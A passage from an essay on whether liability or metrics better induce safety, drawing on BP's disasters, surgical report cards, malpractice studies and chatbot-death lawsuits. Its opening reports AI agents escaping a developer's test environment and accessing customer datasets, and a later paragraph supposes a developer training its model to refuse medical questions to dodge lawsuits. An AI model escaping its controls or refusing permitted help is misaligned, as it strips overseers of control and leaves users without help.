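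California's case has barely begun. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) describes a 22 November newsletter in which Bonta repeated his claim that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety. No ruling had been reported by early December, and the state's account of events remains a set of allegations.

### What OpenAI could have to pay

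The financial harm to Hugging Face was small. Nobody was hurt, the company stopped the attack itself, and the agents accessed five customer datasets. Even if Hugging Face sued and recovered all its losses, the award would barely affect OpenAI.

Liability can work even when most awards are small. Suppose that 99 in 100 escapes of this kind cause $2 million of damage each, and the other causes $1 billion. The average harm is then about $12 million per escape. A developer that expects to pay for all of it, including the rare disaster, has the right incentive. But a developer that expects the disaster to bankrupt it, or doesn't believe the disaster will happen, will treat each escape as costing about $2 million, a sixth of the true average. Weil proposes to close this gap with punitive damages for near misses, where the harm was small enough to compensate but the same kind of failure could have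 caused a catastrophe.

California is seeking civil penalties, any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations, the return of any money or property it improperly obtained, and court orders requiring it to change its practices. None of these remedies depends directly on how much harm the agents did, and the state is not asking for compensation for Hugging Face.

The penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the amount OpenAI would owe depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control once for each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it counted one violation by each defendant for every person OpenAI's statements had misled, and there were a million such people, the total would be $5 billion. The smager sum would not be a deterrent, though the larger might be a strong one. The agents would have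 done the same damage in both cases. A penalty per violation is therefore a metric-based rule, even when a court imposes it after the event.

Surrendering profits could cost OpenAI more, but the amount would be hard to calculate. An internal test earns nothing directly, but careless testing may let the company release a better model sooner. The state would have to work out how much of OpenAI's later profit came from that.

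The court orders may matter most. If the state wins, a judge could require OpenAI to isolate its tests better, monitor them more closely or disclose every loss of control. SB 53 left out these precautions, and a court could impose them without waiting for a catastrophe. But the order would apply only to OpenAI and to the failures the state had already found. OpenAI would still have the same reason to neglect precautions that the order did not require.

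## BP's injury rates, the Texas City explosion and the Deepwater Horizon

It is too early to know whether the prospect of paying will change how OpenAI manages safety, but the oil company BP has a longer record. In 2005, an explosion at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people. Five years later, a blowout (an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas from a well) destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, and killed 11 people. BP was rich enough to pay for both disasters, including an $18.7 billion settlement with the US government over the second. Yet BP judged its safety mainly by counting injuries to individual workers, even though a firm with that much to lose and the means to pay should, in theory, care about every part of safety.

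### Personal safety and process safety

Oil companies distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls, dropped tools and vehicle accidents, which happen often and usually hurt one person. Process safety means controlling dangerous materials and energy so that refineries do not explode and wells do not blow out. Process accidents are rare, but one can kill many people, including neighbours. Handrails and safety glasses protect individuals, but they do nothing about a corroded pipe, a broken alarm or a crew that is slow to notice rising pressure in a well.

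The usual measure of personal safety is the total recordable incident rate. A company adds up its deaths and injuries that need more than first aid, multiplies by 200,000 and divides by the hours its staff worked. A death therefore counts the same as a cut that needs stitches. If a company's staff work 40 million hours in a year, 11 deaths in one explosion raise the rate by only 0.055, and 11 fewer minor recordable injuries elsewhere would offset that increase.

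*Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, lists several disasters that followed good injury records. Explosions at a Phillips chemical plant killed 23 workers in 1989, after the company had gone several million working hours without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. In 2010, an explosion at a Tesoro refinery killed seven people a few weeks after the refinery won a national safety award based on injury records. These cases show that a low injury rate is weak evidence of process safety. They don't show that low rates make explosions more likely, because the list includes only sites that had accidents.

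### Texas City

In 2004, BP's chief executive praised the Texas City refinery for its "best year ever" in safety because few workers had been hurt. Audits and inspections that year found serious process safety problems, which the refinery did not correct. On 23 March 2005, contract workers returned to their temporary trailers after a lunch celebrating their injury record (Insurance Journal, 2012). Shortly afterwards, an explosion during the startup of part of the refinery killed 15 people and injured about 180.

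At the CSB's urging, BP commissioned an independent review of its five US refineries, chaired by former secretary of state James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, which gave it "a false sense of confidence". BP collected some data on process safety but apparently did not understand or accept what the data implied about the risk of a major accident. By the time the data formally reached the head of the refining business, they no longer distinguished one refinery from another. The panel added that other companies also relied on injury rates in this way.

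BP's failure differs slightly from multitask distortion. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer knows that it cannot see some of the work, whereas BP's executives seem to have thought that they could see it. Liability cannot correct that kind of mistake in advance, because it relies on the firm's own foresight.

Cost-cutting was probably a factor too. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, the CSB's chair said that BP executives had challenged their refineries in 2004 to cut their budgets by another 25 per cent. She agreed that continued cost-cutting despite warnings was a fair summary of what had gone wrong. The Baker Panel could not establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety work to save costs, but it found that BP had not always provided enough.

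BP's regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also relied on injury rates. It concentrated its inspections on sites where many workers were hurt, and had made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. A refinery could therefore reduce its chance of an inspection by preventing falls, even if its risk of an explosion stayed the same.

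### The Deepwater Horizon

BP was in charge of the Macondo well, and its contractor Transocean supplied the rig and most of the crew. On 20 April 2010, executives flew out to the Deepwater Horizon, partly to congratulate the crew on having no lost-time injuries. They toured the rig and shared lessons from an accident that had hurt a worker on another rig. The well blew out that night. According to the CSB, the blowout killed 11 people, seriously injured 17 and sent oil into the Gulf for 87 days, causing the largest offshore spill in history.

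On 8 March, six weeks before the disaster, the well had a kick, an unplanned flow of oil or gas into the well that can become a blowout if the crew does not stop it. The crew was slow to respond. BP's rules required a report in its incident system, but nobody filed one, and the manager of BP's well team later said he had not known of the requirement. BP's engineers studied the geology behind the kick but not the crew's delay. The manager described the crew's response as "very poor" only after the disaster.

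BP's main set of safety figures for the Gulf, which staff called the Maroon Book, also left out kicks. For 2009 it showed no deaths and, among BP's own staff, no injuries that led to days away from work. It included some process safety data, such as 26 leaks from BP's operations, 11 of them releases of flammable gas. It also had lines for overdue inspections and completed studies of major accident risks, but BP had not filled them in.

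Even the figures BP did collect had little effect on how it judged its managers. The CSB reviewed the performance contracts of BP employees connected with the well and found targets for injury rates, but not for several of the process safety measures in the Maroon Book. The vice-president for drilling had goals for containing costs but none for process safety. His predecessor described "incredible pressure" to cut costs in 2008 and 2009 and said he had cut hundreds of millions of dollars while increasing production. EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon* reports that the Macondo well was $58.34 million over its original budget by the time of the blowout, and that testimony by the well team's manager suggested BP evaluated him partly on how well he cut costs.

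Transocean had similar problems. It required everyone on the rig to fill in a card each day describing a safe or unsafe act they had seen. Crew members told investigators that safety meetings focused on the number of cards and that the quota led people to submit pointless ones. Some hesitated to report real problems because they had seen colleagues lose their jobs over a card. Seven months before the blowout, Transocean's president, Steven Newman, told senior managers that its supposed early warnings were "all just different incident metrics" and had nothing to do with preventing accidents. The company continued to use them to set bonuses.

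In 2009, safety determined 20 per cent of a senior Transocean manager's bonus and financial results 70 per cent. The safety part depended on the recordable incident rate, a score for how severe each incident could have been, and the number of dangerous dropped objects. Transocean reported its best incident rate ever in 2009, 0.77, although four employees had died at work. The rate improved to 0.74 in 2010, the year of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, and the formula produced a safety payout of 115 per cent of the target. The board's pay committee reduced this to 67.4 per cent because of that year's deaths, but the company told its shareholders that, by these measures, 2010 was its "best year in safety performance".

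Overall, Transocean (2011) paid its top executives 44.8 per cent of their target bonuses. Fortune's *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (2011) reported that five of them received a total of $898,282. It also noted that the board had withheld executive bonuses the year before because of the four deaths. The US Securities and Exchange Commission asked the company to justify both the safety claim and the change of approach. After a public outcry, the executives gave the safety part of their bonuses to the families of the dead.

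### From the company's liability to the manager's bonus

The company pays the damages, but its managers choose most of the precautions. To pass the incentive on to them, the company has to reward them for something it can observe, and it cannot simply base their rewards on the harm they cause.

One reason is that disasters are too rare for a company to tell careful managers from careless ones by their results. Suppose that a careful manager runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of a blowout on each well and a careless one runs twice that risk. After 50 wells each, the careful manager has a 95 per cent chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 90 per cent chance. Yet if a blowout costs $18.7 billion, the careless manager's extra risk adds $18.7 million per well to the company's expected costs. Shortcuts that save $5 million per well look like good management, even though they lose the company money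 on average.

The other reason is that no manager could pay for a blowout. BP could cover the damages, but a well team's manager has perhaps a job and a pension to lose. Liability is weaker for small firms because they can cause more harm than they can pay for, and large companies have the same problem with each of their employees.

So the company sets targets for spending, drilling speed and injuries, which it can observe every month. Multitask distortion then reappears within the firm, even though the law has imposed no metric. In the invented example at the start, liability gave the developer the right reward for both kinds of safety work only because the example treated the developer as a single decision-maker. An AI company that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would still have to decide what to reward in the people who train, test and release its models, and test scores and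 release dates would be the easiest things to count.

BP's engineers had a risk register for each well, which listed what could go wrong and how much it would cost. The register for Macondo put the cost of losing control of the well at $1 million to $3 million. The settlement alone was more than 6,000 times the higher figure. The CSB explains that the team, which had never experienced a blowout, had in mind a well becoming unusable, as had happened to it before. For a risk of that size, BP's rules required further precautions only where they were "cost beneficial", and the team added none.

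Underestimating the cost of a blowout can lead engineers to reject a worthwhile precaution. A precaution that costs $100,000 and halves a 1 in 1,000 risk of a blowout saves an expected $1,500 if a blowout costs $3 million, so the engineers reject it. If a blowout costs $18.7 billion, the same precaution saves an expected $9.35 million. The people planning the well had used the $3 million figure, and the courts eventually charged BP roughly $18.7 billion.

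### Did BP find better measures?

A good reply to this argument is that a liable company pays for the accidents that result from a bad indicator, while a regulator doesn't, so the company has a reason to look for better ones. The company also has more ways to judge its staff. It can ask experienced engineers whether a manager is careful, commission audits, or override a formula that gives an absurd result, as Transocean's board partly did. Better indicators were also available. The CSB suggests counting kicks, timing crews' responses to them, and tracking overdue inspections.

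BP's response to Texas City partly supports the reply. The company accepted the Baker Panel's recommendations and designed a new management system for all its operations, covering process safety as well as personal safety. It developed a method for estimating the risk of major accidents and began sending the board quarterly safety figures. On paper, this was much of what a liable firm should do according to the theory.

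BP's safety reforms had barely reached Macondo by April 2010, more than three years after the panel reported. BP's drilling unit in the Gulf was only starting to adopt the new system, and the well's planners used a risk process that predated Texas City and focused on efficiency. An internal draft in January 2010 warned that risk registers like Macondo's often left out major accident risks, but BP did not revise Macondo's. The board still had no independent member with a background in refining and process safety, although the CSB had in 2007 recommended appointing one. BP's annual report for 2009 highlighted a 20 per cent fall in its injury rate.

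BP left hazards uncorrected even at Texas City. OSHA inspected the refinery again in 2009 and recorded 439 wilful violations. In August 2010 BP agreed to pay $50.6 million for failing to correct hazards, on top of the $50 million it had already paid in criminal penalties over the explosion. The disaster and its legal consequences did not get BP to repair the refinery within four years, which suggests that liability works slowly at best.

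The Deepwater Horizon seems to have had more effect. BP's shares lost 48 per cent of their value in about two months, and its later chief executive, Bob Dudley, compared the disaster to a near-death experience. From 2011, BP's annual reports said much more about major hazards and about how it rewarded its staff for safety. By 2014 Transocean had raised the weight of safety in its pay formula to 30 per cent and based that part on process safety events such as fires, explosions and uncontrolled releases. This is a better measure than the injury rate, but it still counts accidents after they happen, and the worst accidents are too rare for a year without one to show that a company was careful.

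Transocean's conduct abroad is a further problem for the reply. Its own investigators concluded that the risk assessment it had used for the Deepwater Horizon was less effective than those some other countries required. Transocean already knew how to use the more rigorous methods, but said it had not done so because US regulations did not demand them. It may have had less to fear from liability than BP did, since it carried $950 million of liability insurance and believed that its contracts entitled it to reimbursement for some of the claims, but regulation still got it to use methods that the prospect of damages had not.

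### What one company's history cannot prove

BP is a famous example because it had two catastrophes. Other oil companies faced similar liability and also tracked injury rates, but most had no disaster on this scale. A fair test would check, across many companies, whether those that rewarded managers for low injury rates neglected process safety more than the rest did.

The record does not show that counting injuries caused either disaster. The Baker Panel did not investigate the cause of the Texas City explosion. At Macondo, the strongest targets were for cost and production, and they might have drawn attention away from process safety even if BP had not measured injuries. Workers also benefited from the attention to personal safety, which the panel thought BP managed fairly well.

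BP also faced pressures other than liability. OSHA's use of injury rates gave BP an outside reason to watch them, and BP's later reforms followed criminal penalties, official investigations and public anger as well as civil claims. No one can say how much of the improvement came from damages, or how many more accidents BP would have had if it had expected to pay none.

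## Hospitals under quality scores and malpractice law

American medicine allows a better test of liability than the history of one company does. States introduced quality scores and changed their malpractice laws at different times, so researchers can compare patients in states that changed a rule with similar patients in states that did not. Doctors also work under quality scores and malpractice law at the same time.

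### Report cards for heart surgery

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary artery bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published rates for both hospitals and surgeons in November of that year. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, because surgeons who took harder cases would otherwise look worse than they were.

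Statisticians can adjust a surgeon's score only for what is in their data, and a surgeon who has examined the patient knows more. For example, two patients may both have diabetes in their records when one has a much worse case. A surgeon can therefore improve a score by turning away people who are sicker than their records suggest. Surgeons also have reason to avoid risky patients because a few unexpected deaths, even from bad luck, could put them at the bottom of a public ranking. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

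Dranove and colleagues used 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. Earlier researchers had followed only bypass patients, so they could not see what happened to the people surgeons turned away. This study also followed about 1.8 million elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they later had surgery. Hospitals have much less control over which heart attack patients arrive than surgeons have over which patients get a bypass.

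After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were 4 to 5 per cent less ill than trends elsewhere would predict, as measured by their hospital care in the previous year. Heart attack patients as a group had not become healthier. Surgeons operated on more of them, but the whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients also received fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens an artery with a balloon.

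The sicker patients did worse as a result. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by a little over 2 percentage points, against a base rate of 9.4 per cent, and the share who had another heart attack rose by just under half a percentage point. Deaths among the sicker patients rose in one version of the analysis but not in another. Healthier patients did slightly better. Hospital spending per patient rose by about 4 per cent, though the rise was smaller and not statistically significant when the comparison included only neighbouring states.

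Meanwhile, the published figures improved. Among bypass patients alone, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point, close to the drop that earlier studies had found and credited to better care. A score can improve while patients do worse. Suppose a surgeon sees 100 healthier patients, of whom 2 will die after surgery, and 100 sicker patients, of whom 10 will die with surgery and 20 without it. If the surgeon operates on everyone, 12 patients die and the published death rate is 6 per cent. If the surgeon operates only on the healthier patients, 22 patients die and the published rate is 2 per cent.

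The score left out everyone who did not have the operation, although every death in the published figures was real and the states had adjusted for risk with more clinical detail than other public report cards used at the time. Publicity alone changed whom surgeons treated, and a bonus tied to the score would have given them another reason to select patients.

The report cards also helped by making sicker patients more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which probably suited them better. The study covers only the first few years, too short for weak surgeons to leave the field or for others to improve. Dranove and colleagues suggest that states could avoid much of the harm by scoring hospitals on everyone with an illness, not only those who have a particular operation. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness, and the study found no robust evidence that this changed who got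 surgery. However, their report cards relied on cruder data and may have had little influence of any kind.

### What a lawsuit costs a doctor

Patients in New York and Pennsylvania could sue for malpractice throughout these years, but surgeons still avoided the sickest patients. To win a malpractice case, a patient must first show that the doctor had a duty to treat them, according to *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review of research on malpractice reforms. A surgeon who declines a patient may have no such duty. The patient would also struggle to prove that an operation would have prevented a heart attack months later.

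Insurance weakens the incentive further. Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, point out that a doctor's malpractice premium depends on specialty and location, not on the doctor's record. Claims seldom exceed the doctor's coverage, and doctors can pass the cost of premiums on to patients. A doctor who is sued still loses time, sleep and reputation, and any payment is recorded in a national database that hospitals can search.

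Shavell's strictly liable firm minimised x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. An insured doctor minimises something closer to

x + p(x) · q · s,

where q is again the chance of a lawsuit and s is the personal cost of being sued. The harm has dropped out of the formula, although it still has some influence because patients with severe injuries are more likely to sue. The doctor now has two ways to reduce the expected cost. One is to injure fewer patients, which lowers p. The other is to make each injury less likely to end in court, which lowers q and may do nothing for the patient.

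Malpractice lawsuits are also a poor indicator of bad care. According to *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law*, patients seldom file claims for real injuries, only a small fraction of injuries lead to payment, and many invalid claims succeed.

Defensive medicine is care that doctors choose in order to avoid a lawsuit or defend themselves in one. Usually this means ordering tests and treatments that the patient does not need. Suppose a scan costs $500 and has a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing $1 million of harm. The expected benefit is $50, so a doctor who paid for both the scan and the harm would skip it. But the patient's insurer usually pays for the scan, while the doctor would have to explain in court why there wasn't one. A scan also leaves a record that a lawyer can show to a jury, whereas twenty minutes of careful listening is much harder to prove, even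 though it might have helped the patient more.

Doctors can also practise defensive medicine by avoiding risky procedures or patients. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* cites a survey of 282 doctors who had recently faced malpractice claims. About 36 per cent said they had started ordering more tests, and about 22 per cent said they avoided certain patients. Recently sued doctors may not be typical, and people do not always report accurately why they changed their habits. Still, the report cards also encouraged doctors to avoid difficult patients, so liability can reproduce one of the worst effects of a metric.

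### Patients who cannot sue

The best estimate of the cost of defensive medicine comes from the US military. Active-duty personnel cannot sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital, but their families can, and so can anyone the military sends to a civilian hospital. The bar on suits comes from a 1950 Supreme Court decision and was still in force in August 2026, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Feres Doctrine* (2026).

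Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to estimate what happens when patients lose the right to sue. Because military and civilian hospitals also differ in other ways, they measured the difference between the two for family members, who could sue in either place, and attributed the extra difference among soldiers to liability. They also studied the closure of 15 military hospitals between 2003 and 2013, which moved many soldiers to civilian hospitals, where they gained the right to sue.

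Both methods gave similar results. NBER's summary of the study, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), reports that when patients could not sue, spending on inpatient care was about 5 per cent lower and diagnostic testing 22 per cent lower. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients. If liability had been improving unmeasured parts of care, deaths, readmissions and safety incidents should have been more common among patients who could not sue.

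The result counts against the claim that liability rewards every part of safety, but not conclusively. Soldiers are healthier than most patients. In Frakes and Gruber's data, which cover nearly 2.5 million hospital stays by soldiers and other beneficiaries, only 0.47 per cent of patients died within 90 days and 1.54 per cent had a recorded safety incident. The study therefore provides little evidence about the frail patients for whom mistakes are most dangerous. Military doctors are also more likely to earn a salary, so they have less to gain from extra tests. And a doctor who sees soldiers and their families on the same ward may treat both groups similarly, which would make the study understate both the costs and the benefits of liability.

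### Births under different liability rules

Some of the best evidence for liability comes from childbirth. Currie and MacLeod used a 10 per cent sample of American birth records from 1989 to 2001, from states that had changed their liability laws. Some states had capped damages for pain and suffering, and others had reformed joint and several liability. Under that rule, a patient can collect the full award from any one of several defendants, even one only slightly to blame. The reforms allowed this only when that defendant bore at least half the blame.

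Caps on pain-and-suffering damages increased caesarean sections by about 5 per cent and preventable complications by about 6 per cent. Reforming joint and several liability reduced caesareans by about 7 per cent and preventable complications by about 13 per cent. Neither change affected complications that a doctor could not have prevented, such as breech birth. This makes it more likely that the laws changed how carefully doctors worked. Neither change affected newborns' Apgar scores, a quick rating of a baby's condition at birth.

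Caesareans rose when the caps gave doctors less to fear from lawsuits, although the theory of defensive medicine predicts a fall. Currie and MacLeod explain the rise by noting that doctors earn roughly twice as much for a caesarean as for a normal delivery, and that the operation can also save them time. Fear of a lawsuit had restrained doctors from operating unnecessarily, and the caps weakened that restraint. The other reform made doctors more careful because it tied their liability more closely to their own mistakes, rather than to those of a nurse or hospital.

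The evidence for that reform is stronger than the evidence against caps. The estimated effect of caps on complications became imprecise when the analysis left out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas. Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?*, found no association between bad birth outcomes and either malpractice premiums or liability reforms. But in the studies of birth outcomes that Courtemanche and Garuccio collected, six results showed improvements after reforms of joint and several liability, three showed no effect and none showed harm. This suggests that liability improves care more when the person who made the mistake pays for it, which is hard to arrange when several companies build and deploy an AI product together.

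### Professional custom as a metric

American malpractice law is based on negligence, and courts usually define reasonable care by custom, or what other doctors ordinarily do. Each side calls expert witnesses to describe that custom. A doctor who follows it owes no damages, even if the patient is badly hurt, and gets no extra protection for doing better. Custom therefore works much like a metric with a pass mark. It covers far more of a doctor's work than a surgical death rate does, but only the parts that experts can describe and patients can prove in court.

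A court that relies on custom also lets the medical profession set its own standard of care. If nearly all doctors neglect a useful precaution, the court will not hold any of them liable for leaving it out.

*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) uses changes in the legal standard of care to test whether doctors respond to it. States once compared doctors with others in the same area, but most later switched to a national standard, about 16 of them during the study period. The switch raised the standard where care had been worse than the national norm and lowered it where care had been better. The measures of quality included avoidable admissions, cancer screening, injuries to mothers during childbirth, and deaths in hospital after events such as heart attacks.

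In an earlier draft, Frakes and Jena reported that quality rose substantially towards the new standard where the law became stricter, but did not fall where the law became more lenient. Doctors who were already doing better than the law required presumably had other reasons to do so, such as professional pride or the habits of their hospital.

Frakes and Jena compare changing the standard of care to changing a speed limit, and capping damages to changing the fine. Caps had little or no effect on any of their measures. If liability rewarded every part of care, caps should have weakened all of it. Doctors instead responded to what the law required, as people do under a metric-based rule. The evidence on caps is weaker than the evidence on standards, however, because insured doctors don't pay most awards themselves and researchers disagree about whether caps reduce the number of lawsuits.

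### Does liability improve what nobody measures?

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviews 37 studies published between 1990 and 2019, some of which examined more than one kind of outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | No association with liability | Limited or partial evidence of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
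| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety incidents and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

They concluded that greater liability, "at least in its current form", was not associated with better care. Counting studies this way can make liability look less effective than it is, because a study too small to detect an effect counts as much as one that rules it out. The studies are also less independent than they look, because Frakes co-wrote the review and both of the studies with Jena and Gruber described above, and Studdert co-wrote the review and the negative study of births.

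Courtemanche and Garuccio's newer review of more than 100 pieces of evidence found that caps on pain-and-suffering damages generally reduced the use of services other than testing and obstetrics, usually without making patients worse off. The effect on testing was mixed, even though unnecessary tests are the standard example of defensive medicine. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members are potential defendants, paid for the research, but the results are broadly in line with those of Mello and colleagues.

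The main contrary evidence comes from *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, in which Zabinski and Black studied patient safety in hospitals after states capped damages. Zabinski and Black found more non-fatal safety incidents but no change in deaths, according to Courtemanche and Garuccio. This is plausible if liability encourages precautions against ordinary mistakes, many of which death counts would miss.

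Researchers can only study recorded outcomes, but one of these, patient survival, depends on all the care a patient receives, including the parts that no score or court examines. If malpractice law did much to improve those parts, patients should usually do worse when states weaken it, and in most studies they do not. American malpractice law appears to improve some kinds of care, especially where it sets a higher standard or makes people pay for their own mistakes, but there is little sign that it improves the rest.

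This is evidence only against negligence liability with insured defendants. None of the studies here tests strict liability. Most compare somewhat more liability with somewhat less, and only the military study compares liability with no liability.

### From doctors to AI developers

A large AI developer would bear damages more directly than an insured doctor does. It also pays for its own safety tests, so it has less reason than a doctor to run expensive ones that achieve nothing. Evidence from medicine therefore probably understates what liability could do. In some ways an AI developer is more like a hospital, which can change its procedures after a lawsuit. The Incidental Economist's *How malpractice suits might be a (small) quality-improvement tool* describes a study in which hospital risk managers said they learned about problems from claims. However, claims are often misleading, and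 the managers may have exaggerated the claims' usefulness.

Other differences make liability look less promising for AI. Malpractice injuries happen regularly and are mostly separate from one another, and between 75 and 99 per cent of doctors, depending on specialty, face a claim by the age of 65. Doctors are therefore often reminded of what the law requires, yet liability's effect on the quality of care is still hard to find. An AI developer might not face any claims before it causes its first catastrophe.

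Medicine also has settled customs, while AI developers have few. If courts judged a developer by what its competitors do, a handful of companies would set their own standard, and each would have little reason to do more than the others. Frakes and Jena found that doctors improved when courts expected more of them, which gives some hope that AI developers would too. But nobody yet knows what courts should expect of developers of the most capable AI systems.

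Developers could also avoid difficult cases, as surgeons did. A company that feared lawsuits over medical advice might train its model to refuse medical questions. It would face fewer claims, and its safety record would improve. Some of the people it turned away would have no doctor to ask and would find it very hard to sue over an answer they never received.

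## Lawsuits over chatbot deaths and the problem of proving causation

Families who blame a chatbot for a death usually have a written record of everything it told the victim, while few malpractice claimants have a comparable record. But the families must also prove that the person would have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently, and a transcript cannot settle that. Shavell's argument for liability applies only after a court has decided who caused the harm, which is most of what the parties dispute in these cases.

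### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbot characters, most of them created by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, started using it soon after he turned 14 in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had just rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she alleged that the app's characters passed themselves off as real people, and even as lovers, and that her son's mental health declined sharply once he began using it.

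Garcia's claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to a case tracker by Tech Policy Press. Under strict product liability, she would not have to prove that the company was careless, but the doctrine applies only to products. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have usually treated software as a service.

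In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. Conway dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, because its alleged conduct was not outrageous enough, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). She also declined, at that stage, to hold that a language model's output is speech. If it were, the constitutional protection of free speech might block such suits altogether. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis of the issue cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

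Conway wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", but this was not a finding on causation, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the claimant's facts are true. The parties settled before a jury could test those facts, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, had warned that early rulings like this one might give claimants false hope.

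Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company also blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed.

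### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents say that over his last seven months he went from using ChatGPT for homework to discussing suicidal thoughts with it, the Daily Journal reported. They sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims, including strict product liability and negligence claims for both defective design and failure to warn. The Raines say that OpenAI already had technology to cut off requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

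OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It argued that Raine had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that he had misused the chatbot and broken its terms of service (Malik, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*).

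The 100 referrals may help OpenAI less than it hopes, because they suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger. A jury could ask why the conversations continued.

The case has moved slowly. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped it with 11 similar cases and paused them all until a trial judge took over (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The Raines had opposed the grouping, which OpenAI supported. In October, lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father told KQED that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). As of 1 December, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

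### What the families have to prove

A claimant must first show but-for causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct. The proper comparison is with a chatbot that had reasonable safeguards, rather than with no chatbot at all. The Raines therefore need to show that their son would have lived if, for example, ChatGPT had ended the conversations. California courts ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, but conduct normally fails that test too if the same harm would have happened without it.

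OpenAI's evidence about Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts bears on but-for causation. The evidence helps OpenAI only if it persuades the jury that he would have died anyway. His vulnerability is not a defence by itself, because a defendant who injures an unusually fragile person must pay for the whole injury.

The claimant must also show proximate cause, a connection between conduct and harm that is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Courts ask mainly whether this kind of harm was foreseeable. A free choice by someone else can break the connection, and courts have traditionally treated suicide as such a choice, except when the person was in the care of an institution such as a hospital or jail. But a foreseeable act generally does not break the connection, and the Raines' lawyers argue that Adam's death was the predictable result of deliberate design choices.

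OpenAI has a stronger argument about foreseeability when the user harms someone else. A woman sued it in federal court over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

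A civil claimant has to prove that each of these points is more likely than not. Two deaths in the same family can require separate proof. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Courthouse News reported that the two estates sued separately, with the same legal claims. A federal judge let the son's case continue alongside the mother's in state court, partly because the chatbot might have caused one death and not the other, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

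Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but claimants must still prove causation. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

### A hundred similar harms

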